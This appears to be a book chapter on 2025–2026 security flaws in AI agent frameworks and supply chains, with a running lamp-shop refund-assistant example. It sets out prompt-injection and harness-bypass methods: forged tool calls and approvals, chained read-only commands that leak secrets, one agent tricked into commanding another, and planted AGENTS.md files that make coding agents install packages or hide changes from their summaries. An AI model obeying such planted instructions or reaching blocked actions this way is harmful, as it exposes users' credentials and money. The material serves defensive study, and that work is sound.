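LangChain's fix wraps any outside dictionary that contains the mark, so that it comes back as data. LangChain also stopped filling in secrets by default. It answered Cyata's report within a day, published the fix within three weeks and paid a $4,000 reward. Its earlier rewards had not exceeded $125. The flaw had lasted two and a half years, in Cyata's view partly because the mistake was missing code. Someone checking for unsafe loading would naturally read the loading function, but the missing step belonged in the saving function.

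A complete fix was possible because LangChain's saved format, unlike a prompt, has strict rules.

### Two flaws in LangGraph's checkpoints

LangGraph can keep its checkpoints in several kinds of database, including SQLite. The get_state_history function retrieves old checkpoints and can filter them, for example to those where "user_id" is "alice". *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report for Check Point, first describes a flaw in how the SQLite version handled this filter. LangGraph sent the value "alice" to the database separately, which is safe, but inserted the name "user_id" directly into the database command.

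An attacker who controlled that name could therefore rewrite the command and make the database return a checkpoint that LangGraph had never saved. The second flaw was in the loader LangGraph used to read the false checkpoint. The loader let saved data specify a Python function and an argument, and it called that function while rebuilding the object. An attacker could choose a function that runs commands on the server.

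The loader's flaw, CVE-2026-28277, has a severity of 6.8, according to The Hacker News (2026). By itself, it helps only someone who can already alter the stored checkpoints. The database flaw, CVE-2025-67644, allowed an outsider to supply a false checkpoint without altering the stored ones, so neither flaw's score reflects what an attacker could do with both.

The combined attack worked only if a company ran LangGraph itself, used SQLite or Redis as its database, and let the application's users control the filter. The Redis connector had a flaw similar to the one in the SQLite connector. LangChain's managed service uses PostgreSQL instead and was not vulnerable. LangGraph's 50 million monthly downloads are therefore a poor measure of how many applications were at risk.

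Suppose the lamp shop has a page where customers look up their past complaints. The attack can succeed if the page passes on whatever filter the browser sends, but it fails if the developer wrote the field name "order number" into the program and takes only the number from the customer.

Porat's team reported the flaws on November 19, 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite flaw three weeks later, so attackers could no longer combine the two. It fixed the loader in March 2026. Other researchers had independently found both flaws by then.

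### Tool calls without a model turn

An attacker may not need to run new code if the agent's tools can already move money. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of the company Stealth, presented flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. According to The Hacker News (2026), the software ran anything that looked like a tool call from a model without checking that a model had produced it.

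A harness sometimes has a good reason to run a tool without calling the model. If the refund assistant proposes a refund in the evening and the clerk approves it in the morning, the saved conversation ends with the model's tool call. The harness should now run that call, not ask the model to decide again. A simple version might do this:

```
last = final message in the conversation
if last contains a tool call:
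    run(tool call)                      # skips the model
else:
    output = call_model(conversation)
```

This is safe as long as outsiders can't write the final message. If they can, they choose both the tool and its arguments. The model never runs in that case, so its training, its system prompt and any filter on its output make no difference.

The three companies' flaws had different conditions and fixes:

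| Software | What the attacker needed | What the software accepted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's managed AgentCore service | A valid login | A tool call in the final message of a request | AWS rejects tool calls written by callers |
| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) | A way to add events to the agent's saved session | A forged approval for a tool that needs a person's consent | Google compares the approval with the tool and arguments in the recorded request |
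| Vercel's packages for running Codex and OpenCode | Malicious code already inside the agent's sandbox | A request from any process whose command line contained an approved program's file path | Vercel requires a single-use permission for the exact tool and input in the model's output |

Google's flaw had the highest severity score, 9.3, and is the closest to the refund assistant example. The clerk might approve a $38 refund for the lamp, but the old code did not check that the approved call was the one the model had requested, or even that the tool belonged to that agent. The same update also fixed a flaw in an optional mode for resuming paused work, where the program could run a tool call contained in a user's message.

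AWS fixed its own service, but Strands, the open-source library that the researchers say the service runs on, still had a similar shortcut in August. AWS added a warning to the documentation and left the remaining precautions to its customers. An application that uses Strands is at risk only if untrusted people can submit structured messages or change its stored history.

The possible damage depends on the agent's tools, and an agent with no sensitive tools gives the attacker nothing. A $50 limit inside the refund function would still apply.

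### Safe steps that are unsafe together

Each of those flaws results from a missing check. Elad Meged of Novee, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found cases in coding agents where each decision made sense on its own. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes one such case in the software that runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub.

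A stranger submits a bug report that contains commands, and the agent proposes to run them. The harness approves commands that only read information, since they change nothing. By default, it then posts the results on the public page. If one of the commands read a password, anyone can see it.

Anthropic fixed several versions of this attack and paid a bounty each time. Meged says each fix showed him the new boundary, and therefore where to look next. By the last round, he could recover secrets without contacting an outside server, writing a file or leaving anything in the logs. He doesn't consider the fixes careless. He recommends that a harness recheck data when using it, because a result that is safe to read may not be safe to publish.

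Novee found related problems in two other coding agents. Google rated a flaw in Gemini CLI 10, the maximum severity. Novee (2026) reports that its exploit needed no model interaction because it used settings and other inputs that the program accepts before its sandbox starts. *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that an error in OpenAI Codex's rules for read-only files let one stage of a task rewrite the agent's standing instructions, which later stages would then follow. The vendors fixed the flaws before Novee published the details.

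The same thing can happen between two agents. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, examined the GitHub project where Google develops its ADK. One agent sorted code changes, which anyone could propose. It could only read, label and comment on them. A second agent had more authority but responded only to comments from trusted members of the project.

The first agent posted its comments from a trusted member's account, so if a stranger got it to write a comment addressed to the second agent, the second agent would obey that comment. Lisichkin, of the security company Pillar, demonstrated this in a copy of the setup. He presented the comment as part of the project's usual procedure, and the first agent wrote it.

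The attacker could then edit other people's comments and fake an approving review, but a person still had to accept the malicious code into the project. For that reason, Google declined to pay a bounty, although it credited Lisichkin and tightened the project's security.

Soon after his first discovery, Google added two more agents with the same weakness. The second could run only commands that began with "git" or "gh", two standard programming tools. But git can start other programs, so permission to run git was close to permission to run anything, even though a list of permitted commands is usually safer than a list of forbidden ones like PALChain's. The developers would have needed to permit particular actions instead of whole programs.

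### Check Point's findings across frameworks

Porat and Tal also spoke at Black Hat in August 2026. Callahan (2026), in *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test*, reports that they disclosed 11 flaws in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft's Agent Framework and Google's ADK. Tal instead counts 21 findings and 12 CVE numbers for the research, which also covered software from Cloudflare.

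Most of the flaws were of familiar kinds. Besides unsafe deserialization, they included path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send a request to an address they choose.

CrewAI's flaw was in how it read PDF files. Its developers called a function that extracts text, but the underlying library also processed the file's images, fonts and compressed data. Tal says the vulnerable parser dated from 2005. An attacker only needed to get an agent to open a malicious document, such as a receipt attached to a complaint sent to the refund assistant.

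Most of the fixes were simple, such as adding a missing check or correcting a calculation. Microsoft made a larger change by replacing the way its framework saved objects, which was easier because the framework was still in pre-release.

Telling users about a flaw was sometimes a bigger problem than fixing it. Tal's team found two critical flaws in the software behind Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' programs on shared machines. One customer could have read another's secrets. Cloudflare fixed the flaws and paid for the reports, but issued no CVE numbers or security advisory. Companies can also run this software on their own machines, and one that had pinned the January version would have received no warning to update.

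AI models may help find such flaws sooner. In June 2026, Vercel made a separate fix to stop users from forging approvals, and it credited Claude and Anthropic's security team. Tal expects most important software projects to take one to three years to start working this way, because maintainers still have to review and release the fixes.

### Attacks on Langflow

Researchers found most of these flaws before there was any public sign of an attack, but attackers have repeatedly broken into working Langflow systems. Langflow is an open-source application for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen, and its servers can hold the access keys for every model, database and cloud service that the agents use.

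Langflow released a fix for a critical flaw in December 2025, but attackers were still exploiting it in May 2026, according to CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026). By June they were using a file upload flaw that let them write files anywhere on the server, according to ThaiCERT's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Langflow AI Development Platform Actively Exploited; Immediate Updates Recommended* (2026). The Stack (2026) counted it as the third Langflow flaw exploited that year. The security company Tenable had reported the upload flaw in January, and the maintainers took about half a year to acknowledge and fix it.

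Three more followed over the summer. In July, CSA Singapore warned of attacks on another flaw. On August 4, the US government's cybersecurity agency added CVE-2026-9198 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use (Field Effect, 2026). CVE-2026-9198 let attackers bypass the login and run code. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* rates its severity at 9.8 and says it affected servers with the default settings.

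Attackers began exploiting a sixth flaw on August 29, and by September 1 decoy servers had recorded 360 attempts from about 20 addresses, according to Lupan (2026), in *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*. The attackers wanted access keys for cloud services. Lupan warns that an update doesn't cancel a stolen key, so a company whose server was exposed should also replace every key on it.

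Langflow's protection for those keys also had a weakness. IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access* explains that when a user's secret was shorter than 32 characters, Langflow generated the encryption key with a random-number function that isn't meant for cryptography. Someone who copied the encrypted data might therefore be able to decrypt it.

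The file-upload flaw and the login bypass required no prompt injection. An attacker who could reach the server over the internet could exploit them like similar flaws in any other badly protected web application.

### How much is new

Several studies have tried to measure how many of these flaws involve language models. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* began with 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source components, taken from a bug-bounty site for AI software. Five researchers reviewed them by hand and judged that 2,772 were unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, only 41 (35 percent) required a model to take part in the attack, or 1.4 percent of the original collection.

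The researchers divided the 41 flaws by the model's role. They also had AI agents try to repair the flaws, using 20 combinations of agent software and model. The last column is for the most successful combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex:

| The model's part in the attack | Flaws | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| It writes code or a formula that the application runs | 20 | 15 |
| It writes a database query | 7 | 2 |
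| It chooses a tool or the tool's arguments | 7 | 2 |
| It writes text that the application displays unsafely | 4 | 1 |
| It writes output that the application parses or passes on unsafely | 3 | 2 |

On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8 percent of these flaws and about 37 percent of the other 75. The correct repairs were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the others. Models released since then can probably repair more.

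Many failed repairs stopped some attacks but not others, or broke something useful. In one case, LlamaIndex ran database queries that a model had written, and an attacker could use the command "attach" to create files. A repair agent blocked all queries that contained that word, including harmless ones. LlamaIndex's developers instead used the database's permission system to forbid the action.

About half of the 41 flaws had a critical severity score, a larger share than among ordinary software flaws. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study gives two sets of figures for it. The components also came from a site that pays researchers to find flaws, and those researchers may have looked hardest for the most serious ones.

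Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. They found no new type of coding mistake. The most common were the insertion of outside text into code or commands, and unsafe deserialization. They also labeled 100 of the advisories by hand for risks particular to language-model applications. Of these, 44 involved the supply chain, 20 involved an agent with too much freedom or permission, and 18 involved prompt injection. Some advisories fell into more than one group.

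Their first result partly reflects how advisories work. Whoever writes one usually picks the type of weakness from an existing list, so even a new kind of problem gets an existing label. The public records class the Google and Vercel flaws as "incorrect authorization", an old category, but before agents, no program had to check whether a language model had really requested an action. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that the standard records also have no field to show whether a model was involved.

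*Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, compared 21 advisories for applications with 29 for programs that run models on a company's own machines. The applications mostly had ordinary web flaws, such as forged requests and malicious scripts in pages. The programs that run models more often crashed on malformed input or let an attacker run code. A typical application flaw was fixed 41 days after the first vulnerable release, compared with 399 days for the other group. Both durations are rough estimates, because the researchers often had to assume that a flaw dated from a project's first release.

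A larger study, *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (2025), traced 221 flaws in agent applications to 15 root causes in seven components, so fixing any one component would leave many flaws in the others.

### Old bugs with greater consequences

Check Point argues that old flaws such as SQL injection become much more dangerous inside an agent framework. Someone who takes over a LangGraph server may get its access keys, every past conversation, customer records and a way into the company's internal network. Tal adds that a company invites strangers to talk to its chatbot, which gives attackers an easy place to try attacks.

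Check Point has a commercial interest here because it sells protection for agents, and an ordinary online shop's server also holds customer records and payment keys. The consequences of a flaw depend more on what the deployer connects to the framework than on the framework itself. A LangGraph program that summarizes public news could have the same flaw as one that handles refunds and expose very little.

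The argument is stronger for agents with many connections. A company might once have kept its email, accounts and customer records in separate programs with separate passwords, but a useful assistant may need access to all three. The langchain-core flaw also shows a new route for attacks. Unsafe loading was an old mistake, but text from an email could now reach the vulnerable code through a model's reply, which many developers would not have thought of as outside data.

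For the lamp shop, an attacker who can run code on the server is a bigger threat than one who can only mislead the model. The shop's $500 daily limit on automatic refunds is code on that same server, so the attacker can skip it and use the payment key directly. If 2,000 past orders averaging $45 are still refundable, the attacker could refund all of them for

2,000 × $45 = $90,000.

The money would go to the customers' cards, so the attacker would gain little, but the shop would have trouble getting it back. Only a daily limit at the payment service would still cap the loss.

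## 2026: malicious packages, skills and instruction files

An attacker can run code on the lamp shop's server without exploiting a flaw in a framework if the shop installs the attacker's code itself. In 2026 attackers repeatedly published malicious versions of genuine packages that developers use to build agents, and they planted text files that coding agents read as instructions. Both are supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through something they install or depend on.

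### Code that runs before the model

Suppose the refund assistant is a Python program whose packages come from PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install software. A package's code normally runs when a program loads, or imports, it. The assistant imports its framework in the first few lines, so malicious code in the framework would run before the model received any email.

Python can also run a package's code even if no program imports it. Each time Python starts, it reads every file ending in ".pth" in the folder that holds installed packages. These files mainly tell Python where to look for code, but KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) explains that Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". A package with such a file can run code whenever someone starts Python in that environment, even to test an unrelated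 program. The usual uninstall command also starts Python, so it can run the malicious code again.

Any code running inside an application can read its environment variables. For the refund assistant, these might include the model provider's key, the database password and the payment key. Malicious code in a package can copy them all without a prompt injection, so the model's ability to resist prompt injection doesn't protect them.

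### A package the shop never chose

LiteLLM is a package that gives programs a common interface to many providers' models. Some agent frameworks use it, so a developer who installs one of them may also install LiteLLM without having heard of it. The refund assistant could depend on it like this:

```
refund assistant
  -> agent framework    # chosen by the shop's developer
    -> LiteLLM          # chosen by the framework's maintainers
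      -> Trivy          # run by LiteLLM's maintainers during builds
```

In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, explain that their build system downloaded Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised, without pinning its version. Trivy ran in the same environment as every other build step, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers used Trivy to steal these credentials, then uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI on March 24, 2026. The attackers did not change LiteLLM's public source code.

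The malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which led to the attack's discovery. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) reports that the file accidentally launched more and more copies of the program until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose staff reported the attack. Hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion, and the owner's account closed it as "not planned", according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

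LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI controlled the downloads and published the times of the first report and the quarantine. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40 to 50 percent of installations were taking the newest version. Many of the malicious downloads probably came from automated builds, so the number of affected organizations was presumably much smaller than the number of downloads.

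If the lamp shop had rebuilt its assistant once that day, at a random time and with the newest packages, the chance of getting a malicious version would have been

152 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes ≈ 0.11, or about 11 percent.

With a build every hour, at least two builds would have included it.

LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their credentials, paused releases and brought in Google's Mandiant security team. They published a clean version on March 30, using a new build system that runs its steps in isolation. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole program, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

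### Two attacks on Microsoft packages

On May 19, attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package with about 417,000 downloads a month. Developers use it for long-running cloud programs, including agents that need to save their progress. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* (2026) attributes the attack to a stolen PyPI token, which lets its holder upload new versions. The attackers built the altered packages on their own computer and did not need to break into Microsoft's GitHub repository.

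The malicious code ran when a program imported durabletask. It then downloaded a larger program that stole credentials and could spread to other machines in the victim's cloud account. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, also cites a report that this program could erase Linux disks. The attackers uploaded the three versions, 1.4.1 to 1.4.3, within 35 minutes, and Microsoft withdrew them within hours.

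The next target was Microsoft's Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. On November 17, an attacker uploaded version 1.26.1 of its agent-framework package with a .pth file that ran a credential stealer. The rest of the framework worked normally, so users had no obvious reason for suspicion. PyPI quarantined that version after 31 minutes. The attacker could still publish, and uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later, which lasted about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026).

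The stealer copied environment variables whose names contained words such as "TOKEN" or "SECRET", and read the variables of up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that these requests succeeded. In the same article, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argues that replacing stored passwords isn't enough, because a build system that can request new tokens is itself a credential.

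The package had 192,534 downloads a month, but TechRadar estimates that only about 150 people or systems downloaded a malicious version. That estimate assumes that downloads came at an average rate and that everyone took the newest version.

Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker got permission to publish. Taylor (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* on November 25 that the malicious code was in the published packages, not in the GitHub repository. Microsoft had closed the repository as a precaution and had no date for reopening it. It told anyone who had installed version 1.26.1 or 1.26.2 to replace every credential the machine could reach and rebuild the machine from a clean copy. It told everyone else to stay on version 1.26.0.

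### Why a genuine account isn't enough

Checking the publisher's name could have alerted users to postmark-mcp, because Postmark had nothing to do with that package. It would not have helped with LiteLLM or durabletask, whose malicious versions appeared under the projects' real names. PyPI has required two-factor login for publishers since 2024, but someone who steals an upload token can publish a malicious release through the genuine account without logging in.

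Hartman describes a similar attack on Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor. The malicious version carried the marketplace's "verified publisher" badge and was available for only about 18 minutes. In that time, an automatic update installed it on a GitHub employee's computer, and the attackers then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

A package's provenance, a signed record of how it was built, is better evidence than a badge. It can show that a release came from the project's usual build system. But if attackers control that system, it will sign their version too, as happened in an earlier wave of the same campaign. In May, 42 malicious JavaScript packages also displayed forged verification badges on npm's website. The installer therefore has to check the signature rather than rely on the badge, and even a valid signature only shows where the package came from.

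### Skills for OpenClaw

A scanner can examine the code in a malicious package, but an agent can also follow instructions in ordinary text, which contains no code to scan. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, runs on its user's computer and can execute commands and edit files there. Users extend it with skills, which they can share. A skill consists of written instructions for a particular job, sometimes with scripts.

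The lamp shop's owner might install a skill for sorting supplier invoices. If the skill's author added a "preparation step" that installs a malicious package, OpenClaw might follow it with the owner's permissions. The skill itself would contain no program for an antivirus scanner to detect. The model would also treat the skill as more trustworthy than a stranger's email, because the owner chose to install it.

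In March 2026, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested how OpenClaw handled 47 malicious scenarios with six models. Some scenarios hid instructions in documents, while others asked the agent to install packages with misspelled names or read files outside its permitted folder. OpenClaw had few restrictions of its own, so the results depended heavily on the model:

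| Model | Attacks blocked by default | Attacks blocked with added checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The added checks compared each command with a list of suspicious patterns and required human approval for risky ones. This made little difference for the weakest models, partly because the checks examined each command separately and missed attacks split into harmless-looking steps. In the test closest to a malicious skill, the agent had to summarize a file containing instructions to send out the computer's environment variables. Claude and Qwen refused, but Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed the instructions even with the checks on.

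Each scenario accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Shan and colleagues left tests with human operators for later work. The results therefore don't reflect the loss of attention that Anthropic measured among people approving Claude Code's commands.

### A text file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents also read instructions from certain files, which they are designed to treat as trusted. Developers put a file named AGENTS.md in a project's folder to tell an agent how to run tests or format code, and Claude Code has an equivalent called CLAUDE.md.

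In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder with instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software blocked the installation. Nobody knew how the file had arrived, but a website can save a file to that folder without asking. Operating systems make users approve a downloaded program before it runs, but Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) points out that this protection doesn't cover plain text.

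Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then tested the file, mostly with a harmless substitute for the malicious package. Codex ran the substitute in more than 90 percent of attempts. The attack required Codex to trust the Downloads folder, which it does once the user has worked there. The file also made Codex change settings that apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command ran again in later sessions on other projects. A short request to install the package would have failed, but the file buried the request in a long, dull set of engineering guidelines.

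Claude Code was harder to fool, so Weizman and Samet wrote a different file for it, which presented a settings change as part of a company's network setup. Claude Code made the change about half the time. Its requests to Anthropic then went to the researchers' server, along with the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code during the same session.

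A malicious package can plant such a file. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a test package detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this didn't significantly increase the risk, since the attacker's code was already running. That is true of the risk to the developer's machine, but the delay would stay in the program after someone removed the package.

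Malicious instructions can also spread between agents. In controlled tests reported in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), agents saved such instructions and passed them on.

### Which defenses would have helped

Pinning exact versions would have protected most users from all three package compromises. The pins have to cover indirect dependencies such as LiteLLM, not only the framework the developer chose. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records every package's version and a digital fingerprint of its contents. LiteLLM's maintainers could also have pinned Trivy. But a pin doesn't help if an automated tool updates it to the malicious version. Microsoft listed such updates as one way people might have received agent-framework 1.26.1.

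PyPI also suggests a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores any version published in the last few days. Three days would have been enough for LiteLLM, durabletask and agent-framework, but not for postmark-mcp, which OSV listed nine days after it became malicious. A cooldown also relies on someone else installing or scanning the package first, and urgent security fixes need an exception.

A component inventory lists every package and version in an application, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require one for many products. It wouldn't have stopped any of these attacks, but it would let the shop check within minutes whether it had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8. The inventory also has to cover past builds, because a build machine may have leaked its keys and then been deleted. An inventory of only the finished assistant would miss tools like Trivy, which ran only during the build.

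Signed releases could have exposed the LiteLLM and durabletask uploads, since both bypassed the projects' normal build systems. This would have required the projects to sign their releases and users' installers to reject unsigned ones. It is unclear whether signing would have stopped the agent-framework attack, because how the attacker got in is still unknown.

None of these measures would have caught the planted AGENTS.md file. Users can read skills and instruction files before an agent does and avoid starting agents in the Downloads folder, but reading is a weak defense by itself. In a study described in Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*, direct commands hidden in README files succeeded about 84 percent of the time, and human reviewers missed them. The shop could let its coding agent install packages only from an internal list of approved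 versions. That would have blocked the package named in AGENTS.md, but the agent could still have changed its own settings unless a sandbox prevented it.

Keeping credentials separate limits the loss when other defenses fail. The machine that builds the refund assistant doesn't need the payment key, so a malicious package there shouldn't be able to find it. Moving the key to a different program on the same server might not be enough, because the agent-framework stealer could read other programs' variables. The shop could keep the key on a separate machine that accepts only refund requests and enforces the $500 daily limit itself. A compromised assistant could still request undeserved refunds, but it could no longer leak the key.

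## Who takes responsibility in practice

LiteLLM's maintainers, the framework's maintainers and the lamp shop's developer could each have kept the malicious LiteLLM release out of the refund assistant by pinning the software they used. Each could also have assumed that someone else was handling it. Whether anyone prevents such damage depends largely on who considers it their job, which is a separate question from who is legally liable for it.

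### What each party can see

Programmers build large systems from modules, parts they can use without knowing their inner workings. This lets one developer assemble a refund assistant, but it also splits the knowledge needed to make it safe among several parties. The framework's maintainers know how the loop runs tools but not that a shop uses it to pay refunds. The shop's developer knows about the refunds but didn't write the loop. The model provider receives the text sent to the model but can't see whether the shop's code checks the tool calls the model returns.

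Even the instructions may come from several parties. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organization in such a chain can add its own prompts but can't see the others'. If the shop bought its assistant from a developer who had built it on someone else's platform, all three might add instructions to the same context, and none would have read them all.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for how far along the supply chain a party can see. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps their suppliers and customers, but little beyond that. Trivy, the compromised scanner behind the LiteLLM attack, was three steps from the refund assistant. Assessing risk properly requires knowing how a system was made and how people use it, and often no single party knows both.

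A large provider also has more power than its customers, because it depends little on any one of them, while a customer's whole product may depend on the provider. Cobbe and colleagues describe how providers use standard contracts to disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services while keeping the right to change or withdraw those services.

They write mainly about cloud services. With an open-source framework such as LangChain, the shop's developer can read the code and even change it, which isn't possible with a model on a provider's server. But a small shop won't have time to read the code of every package that a framework brings with it.

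Some faults are hard to trace even with full access. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares the parts that go into an AI model to the ingredients of a blended soup. Different combinations of data and earlier models could produce the same behavior, so the behavior alone isn't enough to identify which combination was at fault. Faults in the software around the model are easier to trace, since an execution log can at least show which tool ran and with what arguments.

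### How developers see their own part

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems about the harms they felt able and obliged to address. The participants worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included university researchers, open-source contributors and employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers.

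The participants readily accepted that AI could cause harm, but usually considered preventing it someone else's job. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. Another had built a machine-translation demo from open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, and he expected the client who deployed a translation service to deal with biased output.

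People closer to the finished product could see its uses more clearly, but many still avoided getting involved. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defense clients was glad that program managers handled the customers and thought engineers shouldn't have to be involved. At another company, a contractor wrote the document describing a model's limitations because the permanent staff saw it as paperwork.

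Growth makes this worse, particularly for frameworks. One participant who worked on a machine-learning framework knew all its current clients but expected to lose track of them once there were thousands. His work had involved finding out what users needed, which he could not keep doing if his company achieved its ambitions.

Some participants did act on what they knew. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying individuals, though a determined user could still build one. A company canceled a contract after news reports about how a customer was using its framework. Another participant preferred to distribute his framework to people who had registered an email address, so his team could stay in touch with them. A maintainer could also use such a list to warn users about a security flaw.

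The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and dealt mostly with bias and misuse, not hijacked agents. Widder and Nafus also recruited some participants through existing contacts, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are. It does explain how competent people can leave a known problem unaddressed without anyone deciding to ignore it.

They suggest three responses. Companies could keep their modules but attach documentation that each new owner updates with what it has learned. They could also strengthen the links between modules, for example by using contracts and asking suppliers harder questions. The most radical option is to stop building general-purpose parts and work directly with the people affected. In one such project, the developers met community health workers every week for 19 months to create a patient intake form. A lamp shop can't work this way on refunds,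 but it can ask the parcel company to announce changes to its tools in advance.

### OpenAI's three parties

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), which OpenAI published in December 2023, proposes dividing responsibility among the model developer, the system deployer and the user. The system deployer builds and operates the product, so the term covers both the lamp shop and the developer who assembled its assistant.

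In their example, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model. The system deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have chosen not to let an unreliable agent buy things. Even the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Since all of them could have prevented the purchase, each can blame the others.

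Shavit and colleagues propose agreeing on good practice in advance, so that people can see afterwards who failed to follow it. The main duties divide roughly as follows:

- The model developer gives the model sensible defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money, and tests whether it could help with serious harm.
- The system deployer tests the whole agent in realistic conditions, requires approval for high-stakes actions, gives the person approving them enough information, and provides a record of what the agent did.
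- The user considers whether the agent suits the task and keeps back decisions that are too important to delegate.

They also want at least one person or organization to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they don't settle who that should be. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI runs the model and some tools while another company builds the application, so both are system deployers. They leave the question of how two companies should split one role's duties to later work.

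Framework maintainers have no role of their own in the scheme, although they choose many of the defaults that a system deployer starts with. This is a serious gap for software assembled from a framework. OpenAI had an interest in the result, because the list assigns much of the routine work to whoever builds on its models. But OpenAI also deploys agents, so it gave itself some of that work.

### What companies disclose

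A shop can choose a careful supplier only if it can find out what each supplier has done. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself, not just the model inside it.

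Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight topics. Manus and Moonshot's agent each had information on only one. Only four companies responded to the researchers with substantive comments. Companies may also run tests that they don't publish, but customers can't use those results to choose a product.

Information was scarcest for the platforms on which businesses build their own agents, with 66 percent of entries empty, compared with 44 percent for chat products. These platforms often offer safeguards as optional modules that the customer must switch on. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot's platform as a joint product in which neither side can fully see what the other contributed. The index leaves out development frameworks such as LangChain, which leave even more of the work to the customer.

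### Commands in an MCP configuration

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official code could let outsiders run commands on a server. An application often starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration. OX had been examining GPT Researcher, which let users configure their own MCP server, including this command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any command a user entered would run on the machine hosting GPT Researcher. If the command didn't start a working MCP server, the user got an error message, but only after the command had run.

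OX first suspected LangChain's MCP connector, which GPT Researcher used, then traced the behavior to Anthropic's official code. LangChain and Anthropic both replied that the behavior was expected. Anthropic said the configuration change required the user's explicit permission. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with this way of starting servers, and said developers were responsible for securing the code.

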